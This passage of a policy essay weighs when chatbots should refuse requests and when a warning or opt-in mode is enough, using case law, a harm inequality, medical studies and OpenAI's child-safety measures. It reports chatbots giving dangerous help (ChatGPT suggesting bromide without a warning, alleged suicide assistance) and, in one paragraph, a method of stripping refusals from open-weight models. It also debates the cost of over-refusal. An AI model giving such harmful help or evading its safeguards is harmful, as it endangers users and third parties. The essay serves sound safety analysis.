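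By this standard, the notice "This chatbot is AI, not human" is probably safe, since nobody disputes it. A notice that companion chatbots cause emotional dependence would be easier to challenge while the research remains thin. In November 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked a Colorado law that would have made social media companies warn young users about effects on their health. Lawmakers can therefore most easily require notices that tell people what they already know, and will have more trouble requiring warnings about unwelcome facts, which have the best chance of changing behaviour. Companies can still publish such warnings voluntarily.

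Age checks have done better in court than health warnings. The Texas law that contained the health warnings also required sites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld that requirement by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that states may keep such material from children and that a check burdens adults only incidentally. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, wanted the strictest test because the law burdened speech that adults have a right to see.

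The ruling would help a state defend an age check for a service that mostly produces explicit stories. It gives much less support to the GUARD Act's check on every chatbot user, because most of what people ask a general chatbot for is lawful for minors too. A law could apply the check only to an adult mode, but the Texas law's one-third threshold would not work there, because explicit material might be a tiny share of a general chatbot's output.

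First Amendment protection for chatbots depends on whether their output is speech. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the output qualified. The company had compared its characters with those in video games, which the Supreme Court has held are protected, but had not explained how the two were alike in the relevant way. The law professor Eric Goldman emphasises how tentative this ruling was (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). A better-argued case could come out differently.

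Critics of the ruling think the court should have treated chatbot output as speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the decision a mistake, and FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argues in a brief that it breaks with a tradition of extending the First Amendment to new media. Their case is strongest on users' rights. A person who asks a chatbot to explain a protest law wants ideas and information, and a government that could censor the reply because a machine wrote it would have great power over what people learn. The case is weaker as a complete defence against liability, since a court can hold a company responsible for a missing age check without restricting any ideas.

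If higher courts decide that chatbot output is fully protected speech, a law ordering chatbots to refuse adults' requests for lawful content would face the strictest constitutional test. States would then have to rely more on age checks and factual notices. Product liability instead pushes companies towards safer designs, although the First Amendment can limit damages as well as statutes. In either case, companies may still choose to refuse requests, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private businesses.

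## Which harms can labels address, and which can they not?

A company that may lawfully refuse a request still has to decide whether a warning would do more good. John Stuart Mill considered a similar choice in *On Liberty* (1859), where a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if crossing is merely risky, only the man can judge whether it is worth it, so the bystander should warn him and let him go. Mill also thought the state could require poisons to carry a label stating the danger, but he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would obstruct legitimate uses.

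Critics of refusals want chatbots to warn users and then let them decide, as Mill would have done with a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. But Mill assumed that the man was risking only his own life. If he were driving a bus full of passengers, a warning would not be enough. Mill also made exceptions for children, people who were delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think clearly, and chatbots have users in all of these groups.

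### Four questions about a harm

Mill's example suggests asking whether the harm falls on the user and whether the user can judge the risk at that moment. An adult who reads a warning can consent to a risk to himself, but not on behalf of a stranger. His judgement may also change within hours, so he may understand the dangers of alcohol at noon and not weigh them later that night.

Even a good label will fail for some users, so it also matters whether people can recover from the damage and how bad the worst case is. A simple inequality shows how severity and probability combine. A refusal does more good than a warning if:

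*p* × *H* × (*r* − *w*) > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Here *p* is the chance that answering a request leads to harm, and *H* is the size of the harm. A refusal prevents a share *r* of such harms, and a warning prevents a share *w*. *C* is the loss a refusal causes a user who would have neither suffered nor caused harm.

Suppose *C* is 1 and *r* − *w* is 0.5. If one explicit story in 100 causes regret five times as bad as a needless refusal, the left side is 0.01 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.025. The right side is 0.99, so the warning is better. Now suppose one answer in 10 million about a dangerous virus contributes to a disaster 100 million times as bad as a needless refusal. The left side is 0.0000001 × 100,000,000 × 0.5 = 5 and the right side is almost 1, so the refusal is better, even though nearly everyone refused is harmless.

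These figures are invented. The inequality treats all harm alike, whether a user accepts the risk himself or imposes it on somebody else, so a company has to ask separately who would be hurt.

| Subject | Does the harm fall on the user? | Can the user judge the risk at that moment? | Can people recover? | Worst case | What a label or opt-in mode can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Offence | Replace refusals |
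| Graphic violence in fiction | Yes | Adults usually can | Usually | Lasting distress | Replace refusals for adults |
| Written erotica about invented adults | Mostly | Adults usually can | Usually | Compulsive use | Replace refusals for adults |
| Medical, legal and financial information | Mostly | Partly | Sometimes | Death or financial ruin | Help, if the warning is specific |
| Emotional dependence, flattery and delusion | Mostly | Often not | Sometimes | Psychosis or suicide | Little |
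| Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | Mostly | Often not | Sometimes | Death | Very little |
| Abuse imagery of children, and sexual images of real people without consent | No | Makes no difference | Often not fully | Lasting harm to the victim | Nothing without a refusal |
| Fraud | No | Makes no difference | Sometimes | Loss of life savings | Nothing without a refusal |
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | No | Makes no difference | Often not | Many deaths | Nothing without a refusal |

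### Swearing, violent fiction and erotica

Swearing is the easiest case, since it does almost no harm before a user who dislikes it switches it off. Graphic violence is nearly as easy for adults. A film warning tells viewers about scenes that somebody else wrote, but a user who asks a chatbot for a realistic battlefield story has described the content himself. The main danger is that the chatbot will surprise him, for example by adding torture to a story that didn't call for it. Keeping stories mild by default and letting users opt in to graphic violence deals with this better than putting a warning above every story.

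The explicit short story about two fictional adults also suits an opt-in mode behind an age gate, because an adult reader bears most of the risk, knows roughly what to expect and can stop at any point.

Different kinds of fiction can cause different harms. A story about a named colleague could humiliate a real person, and nightly role-play with one character could lead to dependence. A thriller that contains working instructions for a bomb is as dangerous as the instructions alone. A company therefore can't unlock all fiction at once, and has to consider who appears in the story, how the user engages with it and whether any part of it would work outside the story.

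### Medical, legal and financial information

Refusing a medical or legal question can do more harm than refusing to write a story, because the user may have no doctor to ask or may be unable to afford a lawyer. A bad answer mostly harms the user, although a parent may be asking about a child. People can often correct a mistake, but not after a fatal overdose or a missed deadline for an appeal.

It is less clear how well users can judge the answers. In a 2025 experiment, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. When three language models were given the descriptions directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used any source they liked.

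Much of the models' knowledge didn't reach the participants, partly because they left out important details. The models are now old, and the participants had no real symptoms to describe. Still, a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes wouldn't have told participants which symptoms they had forgotten to mention, while a chatbot that asked about those symptoms might have helped.

People with medical training seem to benefit more. In a Kenyan study from the same year, which covered nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians who had a tool built on an OpenAI model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. OpenAI helped run the study, and the tool checked clinicians' decisions rather than answering patients' questions. Still, the contrast with the Oxford experiment suggests that the reader's ability to judge an answer matters as much as the answer's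 accuracy.

A specific warning can help people recognise a danger they don't know about. In 2025, doctors in the United States described a 60-year-old man who had replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He arrived at hospital with paranoia and soon began to hallucinate. The doctors didn't have his conversation, but when they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, it suggested bromide, said that context mattered and gave no specific health warning. A general disclaimer would have added little, because the man needed to know that bromide is poisonous if eaten.

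Labels can therefore replace some refusals on these subjects, as long as the chatbot states the specific danger next to the advice. If it cannot tell whether a dose is safe for the person asking, it should say so and leave the dose out, which is a safe completion rather than a label.

### Dependence, flattery and delusion

Warnings may work less well against emotional dependence, flattery and delusion. These also harm mainly the user, but each can weaken the judgement a warning appeals to. Someone who relies on a chatbot every night has a strong reason to dismiss a notice about dependence. In the experiment with warning banners, people trusted a flattering chatbot slightly less but remained about as sure that they had been right. A person with delusions may be even harder to reach, because if he believes the chatbot has revealed a secret, he may take a warning from its maker as an attempt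 to hide it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, though some belonged to both groups. These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the problems, because people who are already lonely or unwell may be especially likely to confide in it.

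OpenAI mainly responded by retraining the model. In one of its examples, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model keeps talking with him, acknowledges his fear, tells him plainly that no aircraft can do that, offers calming exercises and suggests that he talk to a friend or a professional. This response doesn't rely on him to heed a label.

In difficult test conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, an automated grader judged 92% of the new version of GPT-5's answers acceptable, up from 27% for the previous version. For emotional reliance, the share rose from 50% to 97%. Clinicians found smaller gains over GPT-4o, with 39% fewer undesirable answers about emergencies and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. Because the two comparisons used different older models, this difference doesn't prove that the automated grader was too generous.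 OpenAI was also testing its own model against its own definitions, and it measured the chatbot's answers, not whether users got better. But a better answer can reach a user who would have ignored a banner. A warning about dependence is most likely to work on the opt-in screen, before the user becomes attached.

### Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders

Suicide is the clearest example of a harm that falls largely on the user but that warnings don't address well. A suicidal crisis can narrow a person's thinking until death seems the only way out, so someone warned that an answer could be dangerous may not see the danger as a reason to stop. Eating disorders pose a similar problem because they can make a dangerous diet seem like an achievement. Both also harm the user's family.

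OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* turns this share into a number of people:

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000

ChatGPT has grown since then. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reported in December 2026 that it had passed 1.2 billion weekly users. If the share has stayed the same, the number is now about 1.8 million a week.

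Both numbers are rough, because some people hide their intentions and software that looks for rare events raises many false alarms. Suppose that 1,500 of every million users are planning suicide, and that a detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. Offering a hotline number by mistake does little damage, so the chatbot can offer one readily, but contacting somebody's family requires more certainty.

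Age gates miss many of the people at risk. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, and later died by suicide. Rules for teenagers would not have applied to her, and an adult mode would have treated her as someone able to choose for herself.

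A refusal alone isn't enough either. A chatbot should refuse to help with a suicide method, but a person who gets only a refusal may close the window and have nobody else to talk to. The allegations in the Raine case show the opposite risk, that a chatbot keeps talking and gives dangerous help. The chatbot has to withhold that help and keep offering support for as long as the conversation lasts. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that long conversations were a weakness, but the company later estimated that its newest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of long conversations chosen for their difficulty. Clinicians also found 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm from the newer models than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health tests.

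An opt-in can still help if it adds a protection, rather than removing one as an adult mode does. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which lets adults name a friend, relative or carer in advance, while they are well enough to choose. OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026) explains that the company may notify this person if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. But the feature helps only those who set it up, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) notes that somebody already in crisis may find this difficult. OpenAI could reach more people by suggesting the feature to every adult who opens an account.

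### Harms to other people

When a user wants help to hurt someone else, a warning shown to the user does nothing to protect the victim. Novelists and security researchers who ask for similar help but mean no harm don't need the warning.

Sexual images of a real person require that person's consent, which a user can't give on their behalf by turning on a setting in Grok. A company could in principle let adults approve sexual images of themselves if it could verify their identity. Children can't give this consent, so an adult mode can't justify generating abuse imagery of them.

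These harms are already common. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* cites a study in which 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialised in simulating undressing women. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, recorded more than 8,000 reports of AI-generated child abuse material in the first half of 2025, 14% more than a year earlier. Offenders also use AI to make fake explicit pictures of children for blackmail and to write messages that win a child's trust.

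A chatbot's warning can't alert the victim of a fraud, such as someone who receives a fake invoice, because only the person who wrote the invoice sees the warning. Some requests for scam messages are legitimate, such as a bank's request for samples to train its staff. A chatbot can help the bank by explaining the signs of a scam and inventing harmless examples, without writing a convincing message to a named customer.

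Weapons have the worst potential consequences. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. AI can write laboratory instructions and help solve problems with experiments, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. But the safety report also found substantial uncertainty about how much this raises the danger, because making such a weapon involves many practical obstacles.

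That uncertainty is a reason to study the risk and to refuse as narrowly as possible, but not a reason to replace refusals with warnings. A warning is unnecessary if the help is useless to an attacker, and it won't stop him if the help is useful. Correcting the label afterward can't undo an epidemic. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, says that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, including through malicious users.

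The evidence on cyberattacks has changed quickly. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the safety report concluded in February 2026 that AI could assist with several stages of an attack but not reliably carry out a long one alone. Within months, the US government was worried enough about cyber capabilities to ask Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Hackers can attack a hospital's computers from anywhere, and patients may suffer before the computers are restored.

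### Objections to this sorting

Someone who is refused an answer can often find it elsewhere, which lowers *r*, the share of harm that a refusal prevents. If a refusal prevents only 5 percentage points more harm than a warning, the left side of the inequality in the virus example falls from 5 to 0.5, and the refusal is no longer worthwhile. This objection is serious, but its strength depends on the harm.

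The argument that users could find the same material elsewhere is strong for facts in any encyclopedia, such as which household chemicals are toxic. It is weaker for help with a failed laboratory procedure, because a chatbot can use the user's results to suggest what went wrong and a web page can't. It fails completely for a sexual image of a real classmate, because the image doesn't exist until the chatbot makes it.

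Suicide prevention offers evidence that obstacles can save lives even when people can get around them. In 1998 Britain limited how many paracetamol tablets shops could sell in one packet. Customers could still visit a second shop, but Keith Hawton and colleagues estimated that deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales fell by 43% over the following eleven years. Other changes may have contributed. But suicidal crises often pass, so the delay caused by a refusal can matter even if the person could find the same information by searching online.

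A related objection is that anyone can download and modify open-weight models. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that they could largely disable refusals in 13 such models by removing a single pattern from the models' internal activity. A developer can't prevent this once the model is on somebody else's computer. So refusals by commercial chatbots do less to stop skilled and determined people, especially where an open model can do the job equally well. They still stop people who lack the skill or patience, and they limit access to abilities that only the strongest closed models have. Open-weight models don't make warnings any more useful, since anyone who can remove a model's refusals can also remove its warnings.

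Others may object that the table is too lenient about erotica, because even a story about consenting adults could affect people other than its reader. A partner might feel betrayed, or a reader might pick up harmful ideas about sex. Research on pornography is divided. In 2016 Paul Wright and colleagues combined 22 studies and found that people who used more pornography reported more sexual aggression. A later meta-analysis by Christopher Ferguson and Richard Hartley found no such link for non-violent pornography. A correlation can't show whether the pornography use or the aggression came first, and none of this research tested chatbot stories.

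If such indirect effects justified a refusal, they would also count against many novels and most alcohol. The case for refusing is much stronger when a user's request targets a particular person, such as a request for a story about a named colleague. But good evidence that a chatbot's erotica made users more aggressive would change the first answer in the row for erotica, and therefore the conclusion.

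Defenders of broad access argue that preventing harm can sacrifice too much. *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI. People accept this trade-off with cars and kitchen knives. Refusals also deny help, millions of times, to people who have done nothing wrong. In security, for example, restricting harmful uses may slow the development of tools that find weaknesses before attackers do, according to the safety report.

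Altman's argument is most persuasive when the people who get the access also bear the risk, as with the explicit story. It is harder to defend when someone else gets hurt. The victim of a fake nude picture hasn't agreed to the risk, and the benefit to other users doesn't compensate her. For security research, giving vetted professionals wider access means that refusals block less legitimate work, without offering everyone the same help behind a warning.

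### Refusing and warning together

A warning that can't replace a refusal may still make the refusal more effective. OpenAI began to combine the two in ChatGPT for people who look for sexual material involving children, a change it announced on 16 November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. ChatGPT already blocked such requests (Technopolis News, *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings*, 2026), so the warning doesn't give anyone access to the material.

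Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes a message that interrupts users, explains the consequences and tells them where to get help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and suspends their access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, though they can still reach specialist support. Repeated attempts may lead to longer suspensions, a closed account or a report to the authorities.

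Unlike a warning on an explicit story, the message is meant to deter. It tells a potential offender about a risk to himself, which he may care about even if he ignores the harm to a child, and offers him a way to stop. Trials on websites found that deterrent messages can make some people turn back from illegal material, and Joel Scanlan, one of the researchers who worked on the trials, advised OpenAI. The refusal protects the child from anything ChatGPT might have produced, and the message may make the user less likely to search elsewhere.

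Penalties make errors more harmful, however. Someone describing the abuse he suffered as a child might use many of the same words as an offender, and a suspension could cut him off just as he starts to talk about it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance on how AI systems should respond to such disclosures. Better detection also helps. OpenAI estimates that its new image classifier flags 48% fewer images than the old one but finds about as many abusive ones, which makes each flag nearly twice as likely to be correct (1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9). At one company that tried it, human reviewers confirmed 72% of the highest-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. That is accurate enough for choosing which images a person should check, but not for closing accounts automatically.

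Other harms call for other combinations of measures. The attorneys general quoted in OpenAI's *Introducing Child Safety Blueprint* want layers of protection that include detection, refusals and human oversight. For weapons, a company can vary how strict its rules are by age while keeping some limits for everyone. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that OpenAI is cutting practical weapons information for under-18s and that some limits apply "regardless of a user's age". A deterrent message might also suit someone who asks for a sexual picture of a classmate, because they may not realise that making one can be a crime. Threatening a suicidal person with consequences would be cruel, so a refusal in that case needs to come with support and a way to reach another person.

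OpenAI's messages are too new for anyone to know how much they add to a refusal. The company could find out by randomly showing some blocked users the message and others only the refusal, then comparing how many in each group try again within a month. The chatbot would still refuse to give either group the material.
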